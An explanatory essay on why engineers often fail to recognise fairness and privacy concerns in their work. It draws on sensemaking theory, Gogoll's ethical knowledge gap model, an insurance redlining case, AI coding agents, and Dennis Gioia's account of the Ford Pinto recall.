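# Why engineers may not recognise fairness and ethical concerns as part of their work

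## What it means for engineers not to recognise an ethical issue

Engineers regularly make decisions that affect other people's privacy, safety or fair treatment, often without thinking of them as ethical decisions. Organisation theorists, sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have explained this in different ways, and their explanations call for different remedies. For example, a course on fairness may help an engineer who is unfamiliar with the idea, but it will do little for one who has already raised concerns twice and been overruled.

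In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Jan Gogoll (2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a cache, a store of copies that lets a program respond faster, keeps users' data for 72 hours after they have asked for its deletion. The developer treats this as a performance matter. Keeping copies takes up storage but makes the system quicker, and 72 hours is a workable compromise. The developer does not consider that users may reasonably believe their data is gone. Gogoll calls this kind of failure an interpretive deficit, in which the developer knows the relevant facts but does not recognise their ethical significance because the profession's working categories do not make it apparent.

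The definition covers only developers who have the relevant facts. Whether 72 hours matters depends partly on who the users are and what the company has promised them. A developer who knows neither lacks information, which is a different problem. Gogoll treats that problem separately, as one part of a larger model of how organisations lose ethical knowledge. It is more puzzling when a senior developer knows that vulnerable people use the system and how the cache behaves, but still sees only a performance trade-off.

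### Sensemaking

Gogoll explains that puzzle using sensemaking, a term from organisation theory for how people in organisations pick out cues, fit them to familiar categories and act on the result. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Karl Weick (2020), who did most to develop the idea, repeats a definition of it as "ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". He describes the process as a loop. People start in a stream of events with no fixed meaning, form a hunch, put it into words and act on those words, and their action changes the events they started from.

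People stop interpreting a situation once they have a plausible account that is good enough to act on, which usually happens long before they have an exhaustive one. As far as engineering goes, "storage cost against performance" is a complete description of the caching decision. It is accurate and leaves nothing puzzling, so the developer has no reason to look for another description, and nobody raises the privacy question. Gogoll makes the same point about a developer who adds detailed logs of user activity to trace faults. Colleagues would rightly call this good practice, but the logs also record people's behaviour, and someone may later use them for another purpose.

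How people first categorise something also affects which cues they notice later. In the Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, the researcher Maitlis gives the first weeks of Covid-19 as an example. Whether governments and scientists treated the virus as flu-like, airborne or containable influenced what they noticed next. A team that has classed its cache as a performance matter will presumably collect response times and storage bills, but not the reactions of people who thought their data had been deleted.

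Weick argues that people stop to interpret a situation deliberately when something interrupts them. Most of the time they are absorbed in their work and cope without deliberating until something breaks. A cache that keeps deleted data but otherwise works interrupts nobody, so it would not get the meeting that a crashing cache would. Even real anomalies can fail to interrupt people. Weick cites Diane Vaughan's work on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which anomalies came to be accepted as a routine part of how the shuttle performed.

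This way of thinking is charitable to the people involved. Weick discusses Scott Snook's study of how two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook came to see the pilots as "good people struggling to make sense" and concluded that he could have made the same mistake. He may well be right about the pilots, but an observer can give this kind of explanation for almost any bad outcome, including one where somebody had a motive to ignore the problem. Henri Schildt has pointed out that the effects of power on sensemaking remain poorly understood, which is a serious gap if the people in question are employees.

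### The technical and the social

Weick's theory applies to any occupation, but engineers' categories help explain why they in particular might leave ethics out of a description that they regard as complete. Technical/social dualism is the habit of sorting engineering work into "technical" and "social" parts and valuing the technical more highly. Wendy Faulkner (2007), in *‘Nuts and Bolts and People’*, observed it among engineers in two UK offices of a building design consultancy, shadowing six of them over five weeks and watching about 20 at work. Engineers commonly reported being surprised by how little of their first job was "real engineering". Asked what they meant by that, they typically replied "calculations and drawings", or just "sums".

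Their actual days looked very different, with at least half the engineers in the office talking at any one time, on the phone or to each other. When they asked whether a design was feasible, they meant both practically doable and commercially viable. Faulkner concludes that the technical and social sides of the work are inseparable in practice and that any boundary between them is arbitrary. University training still encourages engineers to draw one by teaching them to reduce a problem to its physical properties and strip away the social complexity. *Dualisms, Hierarchies and Gender in Engineering* (2000), which draws in part on a pilot study of software developers, describes an even sharper division, in which "the technical" defines the core of an engineer's expertise and specifically excludes "the social".

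Faulkner studied gender and professional identity, and "the social" in that work includes dealing with clients, managing projects and getting on with architects. Engineers might also class fairness as social, but that is an inference. The engineers noticed the social side of their jobs, relied on it and handled it capably, yet many did not count it as real engineering. The dualism therefore fits an engineer who sees an ethical problem but considers it someone else's responsibility at least as well as it fits one who sees no problem.

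### Noticing as the first step

Psychologists study ethical sensitivity, which many of them call moral sensitivity. It is the propensity to notice, analyse and act on the ethical aspects of a situation. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd applies the idea to engineers who build machine-learning systems and divides it into recognition, particularization (building an understanding of the specific problem) and judgment. Recognition is the moment a person first treats a feature of the work as an ethical issue, with or without a prompt.

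The idea goes back to the psychologist James Rest, who in the 1980s divided moral action into four components. A person must notice that a situation affects others, judge what would be right, intend to do it even at the expense of other interests, and carry it out. Failure at any one can prevent moral action, so a developer with excellent moral judgment will still do nothing about a problem they have not noticed.

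In *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, Jennifer Jordan (2007) writes that researchers paid far more attention to judgment than to noticing, even though judgment accounts for only about 10–15% of the variance in moral behaviour. Jordan also warns against taking the order of the components too literally, because nobody had shown that people go through them in sequence. Rest and colleagues later described loops in both directions between the components. For instance, a person who has judged a matter trivial may stop noticing it.

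The Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, one of the oldest tests that Jordan reviews, is meant to measure whether students notice ethical issues. Students observe a dentist with a patient, take over the dentist's role, and explain what they would recommend and what they think worries the patient. Scorers then check which issues of professional ethics the student has noticed, such as whether the patient understands their own condition. Third-year students did significantly better than first-years. This seems at odds with Gogoll's suggestion that long experience may entrench an engineer's habitual categories and make it harder to see a situation in other ways. But Gogoll offers this as a question for research, and dentistry may be a poor comparison because dentists see their patients in person, while developers may never meet a user.

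Jordan found three definitions of sensitivity in use. Some researchers measure recognition alone, some add an emotional response, and some require the person to treat the issue as important. The last definition is a problem here because someone who notices the 72 hours and thinks them harmless could receive the same low score as someone who never noticed them.

### Who lacks the concept

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, described hermeneutical injustice, the wrong done to people when they and others cannot understand their experience because the shared concepts for it are missing. Arianna Falbo (2022) retells the standard example in *Hermeneutical Injustice*. Carmita Wood left a job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department because her boss kept making sexual advances. There was not yet a widely shared concept of sexual harassment,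 and when Wood applied for unemployment insurance she had no words for what had happened. She wrote that she had left for "personal reasons", and her claim failed.

A gap in shared concepts does not hurt everyone equally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* illustrates this with postnatal depression before medicine recognised it, when the doctor's inability to diagnose the condition harmed the patient but not the doctor. In Fricker's cases, the people who most need the missing concept are the ones who suffer. In the cache example, by contrast, the developer lacks the concept, or does not apply it, and the users bear any harm. No one has wronged the developer either, since Fricker's definition requires that the gap come from prejudice against a social group, and no such prejudice keeps engineers from thinking about privacy.

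The reversal removes the reason to look for the missing concept. Women in Wood's position had a constant reason to search for a better description of what was happening to them, and they eventually found one by talking to each other. A developer whose description of the cache omits privacy feels no discomfort, and so has no reason to look for a better one. The users may still understand the privacy problem. Falbo discusses Gaile Pohlhaus's work on powerful groups that refuse to adopt concepts which less powerful groups have already developed. Something similar could happen between a company and its customers, with the customers already having the concept that the developers lack.

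### Six explanations for an engineer's silence

An engineer who says nothing about an ethical issue looks much the same from outside whatever the reason. Six explanations are possible in each of the cases that follow, from an insurance pricing system to the teaching of ethics in engineering courses, and each would leave different evidence. Asking engineers about an issue draws their attention to it, so a developer who is asked whether a cache raises a privacy problem may notice the problem only because of the question. What engineers say or write before anyone asks is therefore better evidence of what they recognised than what they say afterwards.

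1. The concept is missing. The engineer has never met an idea under which the fact would count as a problem, for example that a system can treat groups unfairly without anyone intending it. The evidence would be an engineer who cannot name the issue even with the relevant fact in plain view, and who can do so after learning the concept. For privacy this is rarely believable, since practically every developer knows the word.

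2. The engineer knows the concept but nothing cues it. Here the engineer stays silent when left alone and names the issue readily once a question, a form or a complaint brings it up. The best evidence would be two groups with the same training, only one of which gets the prompt. Falbo shows that a familiar concept can also crowd out another. When a court tried the Stanford athlete Brock Turner for sexual assault, people had the concept of a rapist, but Turner fitted the image of a "golden boy", and the two clashed. "Performance" may crowd out "privacy" in a less dramatic way.

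3. The engineer sees the issue and assigns it to another role. Such an engineer can describe the problem and say whose job it is, usually that of the legal or compliance team. A division of labour like this may be quite sensible. It matters, then, whether the other team received the question along with the technical detail needed to answer it.

4. The engineer sees the issue but lacks the power to act. The evidence would be private notes, confidential interviews or a record of objections that managers overruled. Gogoll's term credibility attenuation belongs here: an engineer's ethical concern loses force as it passes to people in other roles, who may turn it into a purely technical task or tell the engineer that it lies outside their field. Engineers who expect that reception may not speak at all.

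5. The engineer does not care, or is paid not to. If so, behaviour should change with a bonus, a deadline or the threat of a fine, while knowledge stays the same. Economists study such cases under the name of principal-agent theory, which concerns people who act for others but have interests of their own. Gogoll finds the theory a poor fit, because ethical knowledge fails to reach decisions even when everyone means well. That shows that incentives are not the whole story, but it does not rule them out in any particular company.

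6. The engineer has considered the issue and disagrees. One could defend the 72 hours: a short delay might let support staff restore an account that somebody deleted by accident. The evidence would be reasons that address the users' interests and that the engineer still holds when free to speak. Reasons on record from the time of the decision count for most, since people are good at making sense of their conduct in retrospect. Gogoll does not discuss this possibility, and a researcher who is certain that an issue exists will be inclined to count disagreement as blindness.

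Only a missing concept or a missing cue counts as an interpretive deficit in Gogoll's sense, but the boundaries are not firm. An engineer whom managers have overruled several times may eventually stop looking for ethical issues. A test would then show a failure to notice, even though the original problem was a lack of power.

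## An insurance pricing system: the argument stated in full

The caching example involves one developer and one decision. Gogoll also describes a larger hypothetical case in which data engineers build a pricing system for an insurance company. The system collects customers' purchase histories, addresses and credit scores and turns them into risk profiles, which the company uses to set prices. One step matches each address to its census block, a small area for which the census publishes figures, and adds data about the people who live there. Race is not one of the inputs, but neighbourhoods differ so much by race and income that the census data brings both into the risk profiles. The company may therefore charge people more for living in a Black or poor neighbourhood. Gogoll calls this automated redlining, after the American lenders who once marked such neighbourhoods on maps and refused to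 lend there.

Real insurers' prices show similar patterns. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analysed premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois and found that every insurer quoted $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. The data covered whole zip codes and measured race only indirectly, so the figures illustrate a method and do not prove a case against any particular insurer.

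Leaving race out of a model does not remove the difference either. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) compares prices from a model that includes race with prices from one that omits it. The price gap between racial groups was smaller when the model omitted race, but it remained, probably because other variables acted as proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as the census data does for race in Gogoll's case.

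### Five departments and five facts

Gogoll argues that three mechanisms keep a company like this from acting on what its own staff know. One is dispersal, in which the relevant facts are spread across the staff and nobody knows all of them. The data engineer knows that the system adds census data and that this data correlates with race and income. The actuaries, who calculate the insurer's risks, know that the scores will determine the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions ban race as a rating factor but leave the legality of proxies unclear. Marketing staff know that the company advertises its fairness, and managers know that it ought to avoid proxies, if only for its reputation.

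The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. Much of that knowledge is local, quickly out of date and hard to put into words. Markets work without a planner because prices summarise this knowledge. A manufacturer who sees the price of a metal rise uses less of it, without having to know why it became scarce. Inside a company, budgets and performance targets convey a little of this kind of information about costs, but Gogoll points out that there is no equivalent for ethics. A discriminatory variable does not show up as an expense, at least until someone outside the company discovers the harm.

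Companies often ask their engineers to report anything with ethical implications. Gogoll thinks this cannot work well, because engineers would already need to understand the context to know which of thousands of technical details to report.

The case probably overstates how much an engineer needs to know, though. The company's advertising makes the pricing hypocritical, but the pricing would be questionable without it. Knowing that the data tracks race and that the scores set prices is enough to raise the issue, and an engineer building a pricing system most likely knows both.

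### A useful predictor

Gogoll uses the interpretive deficit to explain why that engineer still says nothing. Data engineers judge a variable by whether it makes predictions more accurate and whether the data is clean. Census data does well on both counts, so the engineer treats it as "data enrichment" and gives it no further thought. The engineer may even know in the abstract that geography correlates with race but, according to Gogoll, lacks a way to get from "this variable predicts well" to "we are building a redlining system".

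Of the six explanations for an engineer's silence, a missing cue seems to fit this case best. A missing concept is also possible, because Gogoll does not say whether the engineer has heard of proxy discrimination.

An engineer or actuary might also disagree that the pricing is unfair, holding that a price is fair if it reflects the expected cost of claims, whoever pays it. Specialists use different standards of fairness. A test for proxy discrimination checks whether a variable acts as a stand-in for race, whereas conditional demographic parity requires that groups with the same legitimate risk factors pay the same. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* notes that meeting either kind of standard does not guarantee meeting the other. A team could think hard about all this and still keep the census data, and its system would look the same from outside as one built by a team that never thought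 about it.

In some places the law now provides a cue. Colorado requires insurers to have controls that determine whether their use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models discriminates unfairly by race, as the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher explains in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The rule first applied to life insurers. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the state extended it to car and health insurers in 2025, with full compliance due by July 2026. The society says the rule covers data such as credit scores and shopping patterns, both of which Gogoll's imaginary insurer uses. If that insurer operated in Colorado, someone at the company would have to ask about race, but would still need to find out about the census step.

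Even experienced engineers may not see the problem without help from the law. Gogoll accepts that experience narrows the gap in knowledge, because people who have spent years in one business learn about its customers, regulators and past mistakes. But this knowledge is of limited use when they move to a new product, and the company loses it when they leave. Gogoll also worries that experience entrenches technical categories, which Weick called enactment lock-in. A senior engineer might therefore know every relevant fact and still be quicker than a junior to see a useful predictor rather than a problem.

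Gogoll leaves this suggestion open. A fair way to test it would be to give junior and senior engineers the same facts about a system and compare what they notice. Otherwise, the senior engineers' better knowledge of the business could hide any effect of habit.

### Raising the concern

Suppose the engineer does make the connection and tells a manager that the census data is "basically encoding race or poverty". Gogoll's third mechanism, credibility attenuation, then applies. The manager might ask for a statistical analysis, which turns an objection to the design into a measurement task. Or the manager might refer the matter to the legal department, whose staff do not understand the census step and send back advice to "proceed with caution", which the engineers cannot act on. Colleagues might also reply that the team only builds the model and the actuaries decide how to use it. Widder and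 Nafus have documented this way of passing on responsibility among AI developers.

Gogoll does not think managers behave this way out of bad faith. No one in a large company can check every claim, so people sensibly believe engineers about software and lawyers about law. But the engineer's concern depends on both a technical detail and a judgment about what that detail means for customers, and the company has given the engineer authority over only the technical part. Gogoll describes this as relying on developers to produce working code without trusting what they say about its ethics.

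Some of these responses are more reasonable than Gogoll allows. Asking for an analysis is a sensible first step, because the engineer might be wrong about how much the census data affects prices. But the analysis can mislead. Huang and Hooker applied the standard test for proxy discrimination to their 34 insurers, and it flagged none of them. The test runs two regressions, one with race and one without, and checks how far the weight on another variable shifts between them. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that shift treats the two regressions as independent, even though both describe the same prices. It therefore overstates the uncertainty, which makes real shifts look like noise. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant at all 34 insurers and large enough to flag at 16. An engineer who raised a valid concern and ran the standard test as asked could easily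 have found no proxy discrimination.

### The gap as a formula

Gogoll also puts the argument into symbols. They describe a single decision, such as the decision to add the census data.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Implementation facts, about how the system works |
| X | Contextual facts, about how people use it and whom it affects |
| R | Ethically relevant relations: pairs of one fact from I and one from X that matter ethically when put together |
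| V | Visible relations: those for which at least one person has both facts |
| Vₐ | The relations visible to a particular person, a |
| Lₐ | The relations that person a actually recognises |
| τ | Uptake: how much force a concern keeps when one person passes it to another, from 0 to 1 |
| θ | The lowest uptake at which a concern still counts as effective |
| U | Relations that someone recognises and communicates with uptake of at least θ |

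Vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set, so |R| is the number of ethically relevant relations. Gogoll then defines two quantities:

Hₐ = 1 − |Lₐ| / |Vₐ|

G = 1 − |U| / |R|

H, a person's interpretive deficit, is the share of the relations visible to them that they fail to recognise. An engineer who has the facts for four relations but recognises only one has an H of 0.75. G, the ethical knowledge gap for the whole decision, is the share of all relevant relations that never become actionable.

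In Gogoll's worked example, a decision involves ten ethically relevant relations. Six of them are visible to somebody, staff recognise three of those six, and one of the three gets enough uptake to influence the decision. G is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

Oddly, the definitions leave the redlining problem out of V. V includes a relation only if a single person has the facts for it, and in Gogoll's account the redlining problem takes knowledge from five departments that no one person holds. The engineer's failure to see the problem therefore adds nothing to H. To count as an interpretive deficit, the problem has to be broken into smaller pairs, such as "the data tracks race" and "the scores set prices".

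H can also go up as an engineer gets better at noticing problems. If a junior has the facts for two relations and recognises one, the junior's deficit is 0.5. If a senior has the facts for six and recognises two, the senior's deficit is 0.67, despite recognising twice as many. Individual deficits also don't determine what a team recognises. If three people had the facts for the same six relations and each recognised two that the others missed, each would have a deficit of 0.67, but together they would recognise all six.

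The result depends on who decides what belongs in R. Two people who disagree about whether risk-based prices are fair will draw up different lists and so calculate different gaps for the same company. G also gives every relation equal weight, so a trivial rounding error counts as much as racial discrimination. Gogoll calls the model schematic and does not offer it as a measuring instrument, which seems right.

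### Whether one remedy helps

Gogoll claims that no single remedy, such as ethics training or a review board, can close the gap. Gogoll also makes the stronger claim that fixing one mechanism while leaving the others alone "produces no net improvement". The worked example supports only the first claim.

The company acts on about a tenth of the relations. Six in ten are visible, staff recognise half of those, and the company acts on a third of the ones staff recognise (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.1). The table shows how G changes when the company raises one or more of these proportions to 100% and the rest stay the same.

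| What the company fixes | Relations acted on, out of 10 | G |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.9 |
| Visibility | about 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Recognition | 2 | 0.8 |
| Uptake | 3 | 0.7 |
| Visibility and recognition | about 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Visibility and uptake | 5 | 0.5 |
| Recognition and uptake | 6 | 0.4 |
| All three | 10 | 0 |

Perfect training in recognition would double the number of problems that the company acts on, and perfect uptake would triple it. Either would help, but would leave most of the gap open. The figures support combining the remedies, because the company would act on one more problem if it fixed only recognition, two more if it fixed only uptake, and five more if it fixed both.

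Gogoll would need a further premise to conclude that each remedy alone would bring "no net improvement". The premise could be that at least two of the proportions are zero. If staff recognise no concerns and managers listen to none, training staff only produces concerns that managers ignore, and making managers more receptive doesn't help because staff raise no concerns. If only one proportion were zero, raising it would help. The premise could also be that the proportions change when a remedy is applied. Managers may have time for only one ethical concern per decision, in which case doubling the number of concerns would halve the share they consider. Or engineers who have learned to spot problems may raise several, get nowhere and give up. These things probably happen in some companies, but Gogoll gives no evidence that they happen in general.

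### Awareness without a route to the decision

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* is a conceptual paper. Gogoll collected no data, invented the insurance case and chose the numbers to illustrate the formula. The evidence for the three mechanisms comes from other people's research, and some of it fits poorly with the interpretive deficit. Several of the studies Gogoll cites, including interviews and workshops by Holstein, Madaio and their colleagues, found practitioners who knew that their systems could raise ethical issues.

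Gogoll is aware of this and replies that these practitioners lack a way to connect their general awareness to the technical decision in front of them. They may know that their system handles sensitive data or affects vulnerable people, but not relate this to a particular cache or variable. This is plausible. Similarly, many people know that salt raises blood pressure but do not think about it while cooking.

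However, the reply considerably narrows the claim to a failure by engineers to apply a concept they already have, which is a much smaller problem than a profession without ethical categories. This narrower claim also covers only part of what the studies found. Practitioners complained of unclear responsibilities and limited authority, which are obstacles for people who have already seen the problem.

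### The translation layer

Gogoll's remedy is a "translation layer", an organisational practice that tackles all three mechanisms together. It has to help engineers learn how customers will encounter the product, and help actuaries and lawyers learn what the software does. Developers also need new working categories that let them see an ethical issue in a technical choice. And the company has to give their ethical observations weight, for example by making them a required part of certain decisions.

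The practice would follow the three phases that Gogoll and Niina Zuber set out in *Introduction to Ethical Software Development* (2026): identification, deliberation and implementation. At the insurer, engineers and actuaries might first review the list of variables together, alongside some past cases of redlining. A meeting would follow, at which the engineers' objections had to be answered. The team would then implement its conclusion, perhaps as an automatic test that blocks a new version of the model if prices differ too much between neighbourhoods of equal risk.

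The balance between these tasks depends on the issue. Some concerns come with the technology. Any system that classifies people can treat groups unfairly, so training and bias audits can prepare engineers for that. Other concerns depend on the field. For example, a wrong classification matters far more in medicine than in film recommendations. Engineers cannot learn that from the code, so they need contact with people who know the field.

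In Gogoll's view, many software teams already have part of a translation layer because they use agile methods. These divide work into short cycles called sprints, with regular meetings and little hierarchy. Developers find it easier to speak up, and a product owner, who represents customers and other stakeholders, brings in knowledge of the context. But the product owner rarely hears about details like the 72-hour cache, because developers mention such details only if they already consider them important. Short cycles also keep the team focused on what it can ship next. Gogoll therefore proposes "ethical interrupts", regular pauses in which the team returns to basic questions about the product.

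Gogoll deliberately gives no blueprint and says that each organisation has to work out its own version. This makes the proposal hard to test, because a defender can blame any failed remedy on neglect of one of the three mechanisms. The proposal also takes money and time. In an interview with bidt, the Bavarian research institute that funded the book, Gogoll says that developers need time, resources and incentives to raise ethical questions, and that this is difficult where speed to market is all that counts. The proposal therefore depends partly on incentives, which have only a minor place in the theory.

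### When AI agents write the code

Gogoll's argument assumes that some developer knows what the code does. This is less certain now that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write much of the code. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that an agent adding a feature also determines how long the feature keeps users' data and whether personal data goes into the logs. If a developer approves the change without noticing, nobody may have made those choices deliberately. In Gogoll's terms, nobody then knows the implementation fact, so the relation is no longer in V and the problem is no longer an interpretive deficit.

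Experiments suggest that people understand generated code less well. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program themselves and produce another with an AI chat tool. Participants then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both programs. On average, they finished 20% faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. In Balepur, Baumler and colleagues' *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 students built a website using either a coding agent or a chatbot that could not edit their code. The agent made the initial task easier. Its users understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it without help, but they still preferred the agent.

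These were small tasks, and Oertel and colleagues used an open model far behind the best ones of late 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its users don't necessarily know more about what it wrote, and they may well check it less.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for the cumulative effect on a team, which gradually loses its shared understanding of its own system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports that practitioners notice gaps in that understanding mainly when they have to change or explain the code.

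Developers write instruction files that tell agents how to behave, and these files show what developers think of without a researcher asking. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 of them from public software projects. About 15% contained something on privacy or security, and 5.6% contained something on fairness. When the researchers read 93 of the fairness files closely, they found instructions about translating text and making software accessible to disabled users, but nothing about discrimination or bias. This fits Gogoll's account, because developers seem to write about fairness where it is already an engineering task. But most of these projects probably do not score or price people, so their developers may have had little reason to mention discrimination.

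AI could also reduce dispersal. Participants in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described using it to gather information about a project that would otherwise have taken days of reading and meetings. The insurer's data engineer could presumably find out in minutes which products use the risk scores, provided someone had written it down, which often nobody has. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) warns that knowledge of the field and the reasons behind a design tend to stay in people's heads, where AI tools cannot read them. Participants in a discussion reported in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expect agents to hold the engineering knowledge and humans the organisational knowledge. The split Gogoll describes between engineers and their colleagues would then become a split between agents and humans.

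Gogoll told bidt that coding assistants do not understand the social or moral context of the code they produce, so developers must do more of the scrutiny. The claim about the assistants is debatable, because a model trained on law and medicine as well as software may be able to explain proxy discrimination when someone asks, and it does not share an engineer's professional habits. Making sure someone asks is harder. Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name the kinds of choices an agent must refer to a human, and have it list every choice that the task did not specify. For the cache, the agent would then list the 72 hours for a developer to approve or reject. No one has yet tested these suggestions with software teams.

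## Ford's recall office: an insider explains what he did not see

Dennis Gioia, who had an engineering degree, faced a real decision, unlike the engineers Gogoll invented for the caching and insurance examples. He became Ford's field recall coordinator in 1973 and twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Gioia later taught management, and in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) he tried to explain why he had not seen the decision as an ethical one.

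Gioia had seemed unlikely to miss an ethical issue. As a student he demonstrated against the Vietnam War, wore his hair long and criticised the conduct of big companies in his MBA classes. When he joined Ford in 1972, he told his astonished friends that he could change business more effectively from the inside. The work was exciting and well paid, and he was soon competing with other new MBAs for recognition. Ford's staff felt under attack from regulators and foreign competitors, and Gioia, who had by then cut his hair, began to wonder whether he was one of "us" or "them".

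As recall coordinator, Gioia ran the recalls already under way, watched incoming reports for new faults and made the first recommendation on whether to recall a car. He inherited about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety. One concerned the front wheels on 12 heavy trucks, and another concerned the power steering pumps on millions of cars. Ford's legal office required staff to use the word "condition" instead of "problem" in public, even in service bulletins, because "problem" might sound like an admission of fault.

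### Two votes against a recall

One of the files Gioia started was on Pintos "lighting up", as a field representative put it, after collisions at apparently very low speed. Gioia treated something as a problem only if it happened often or had a directly traceable cause. There were few reports of Pinto fires, and the fires had no directly traceable cause. One report came with detailed photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special.

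Gioia describes the job as the busiest he ever had. Cases looked so alike that he sometimes confused the facts of one with those of another. A colleague said there was only time to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones", and the Pinto counted as a little one. Early on, Gioia sometimes woke at night worrying that he had left a stranger at risk. The worry soon faded, and he came to think that strong feelings would stop him from choosing rationally between cases.

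Gioia later saw a crumpled, burnt Pinto at a depot that some staff called the "Chamber of Horrors". He felt immediate revulsion and soon submitted the case for a preliminary review, even though the file contained little evidence. His colleagues, who had not seen the car, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

The recall office did not yet know about Ford's own crash tests. According to Gioia, the company had tested 11 cars, and eight had potentially catastrophic tank ruptures. The other three had some extra protection for the tank. When the results reached the recall staff, they reconsidered the case and compared the Pinto with competitors' small cars. They found it "the worst of a bad lot", but not by much, and it seemed hard to justify recalling a car so similar to others on the market. Gioia again voted with the majority.

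He left Ford in 1975. Press criticism grew, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation in 1977. The agency concluded the following year that the fuel system was defective. Ford then agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles, including a nearly identical Mercury model. The repair consisted of a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield to keep bolts from puncturing the tank.

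### How a script works

Gioia's explanation comes from cognitive psychology. A schema is a mental framework for organising information, and a script is a schema that also includes what to do in a familiar situation. The psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea in the 1970s. A script saves effort because people do not have to work out each new case from scratch.

The recall office would have handled reports roughly like this. The coordinator compares each report with a mental picture of a typical safety defect, which includes frequent failures or a clear mechanical cause. If the report matches, the coordinator follows the familiar steps of gathering information, finding the affected cars and proposing a recall. Otherwise, the coordinator files it and takes up the next one. After hundreds of reports, the coordinator makes this comparison with almost no thought.

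Gioia adds that the Pinto reports did fit the pattern of a normal accident, in which a car crashes and sometimes burns. A report that made no sense might have got more attention than one with such a familiar explanation. People also tend to fill gaps in a report with what they expect to find, so a missing cause may not bother them. Gioia thinks experienced people may be especially prone to overlook what seems obvious to others, and Gogoll suspects something similar of senior engineers.

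A person can overlook ethical problems in this way without having bad values. Gioia believes that his convictions were sincere, but that he had no script for acting on them inside a company. He could not use the principle "Business should be responsible" to tell which of 100 files deserved attention. Ford gave him detailed criteria for that, but they did not include ethics, so he could follow them without seeing a moral question, even when the file contained photographs of a car in which people had died.

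The photographs should perhaps have made Gioia stop and think. He writes that after he had suppressed distress for months, muted emotion became part of the script itself. At least for people whose work trains them to control their feelings, he rejects the view, held by many psychologists following Susan Fiske, that emotion is the part of a schema people reach first. Only the burnt car made him look at the case again, as an interruption does in Weick's theory of sensemaking. But he and his colleagues then discussed the case using the office's usual criteria, and the interruption ended.

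### Decisions without a dilemma

Gioia uses his experience to question most models of ethical decision-making in organisations, including work by Lawrence Kohlberg and Linda Treviño. He thinks these models assume that people who meet a moral dilemma recognise it and think about it. Kohlberg, for instance, studied moral development by giving people dilemmas and asking what someone should do and why. That method can test how well people reason about a dilemma, but not whether they would have noticed it among 100 recall files. The objection applies less to James Rest's model, which includes noticing as a separate component.

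This explanation also calls for different remedies. Gioia expects little from codes of ethics, which are usually too general to connect with a particular task. He prefers training in which participants act out a familiar routine until something interrupts it and draws attention to the ethical issue. The aim is to build a point into the script where the person stops and thinks. For a recall coordinator, a rule could do this by requiring a separate review of any reported death, however few reports there are. Gioia does not propose this rule, but it would have triggered a review of the report with the photographs.

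### Reasons to doubt the account

Gioia wrote this nearly 20 years after the events, when he had already spent years studying scripts. The theory may have shaped his memories as well as helped him understand them. He also had a personal stake in the answer. When he taught the case to MBA students with himself as the subject, some called him a charlatan and a moral failure, and "fallible information processor" is a much kinder description. Gioia admits that readers may find the analysis self-serving, and he does not claim that it explains more than the alternatives he lists, which include that he was never very ethical, that he was afraid for his job and that the company had won him over.

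Some details of Gioia's account fit the theory poorly. He recalls knowing that he could recommend most of the cars on his safety list for recall "on moral grounds", at the risk of looking like a "bleeding heart", so he was able to describe his work in moral terms. He also took seriously the fact that lives depended on him. He seems to have recognised that the job as a whole was a moral matter but treated each file as a technical one.

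The distress he describes is also ambiguous. Although he had learned to suppress it, it was still a response to something, and the nights he lay awake suggest that he had noticed the human stakes. If so, he had a cue and learned on the job to ignore it, because a coordinator who responded to every such feeling could not have done the work.

Scripts also explain the filing of the early reports much better than they explain the votes. A busy man who skims a report and files it is plausibly acting automatically. But at the meetings, a group discussed the evidence and gave reasons, and at the second meeting they had the crash test results. Gioia replies that even deliberate thought depends on schemas. That is probably true, but if all deliberation counts as scripted, including a decision to recall, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

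Gioia's later opinions suggest disagreement, one of the six explanations for an engineer's silence. For several years after he first taught the case, he still believed he had voted correctly, even though he had left Ford, had plenty of time to think and faced students who insisted that the issue was a moral one. He later decided that he should have done everything possible to get the cars off the road. A missing cue cannot explain why he kept his earlier view for so long. Either he had reasons that he found convincing, or he was defending his past conduct.

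Gioia owned a Pinto while he was handling the reports, and he later sold it to his sister. This makes it hard to believe that he knew the car was deadly and did not care. It fits equally well with his failing to notice the danger and with his judging the risk acceptable.

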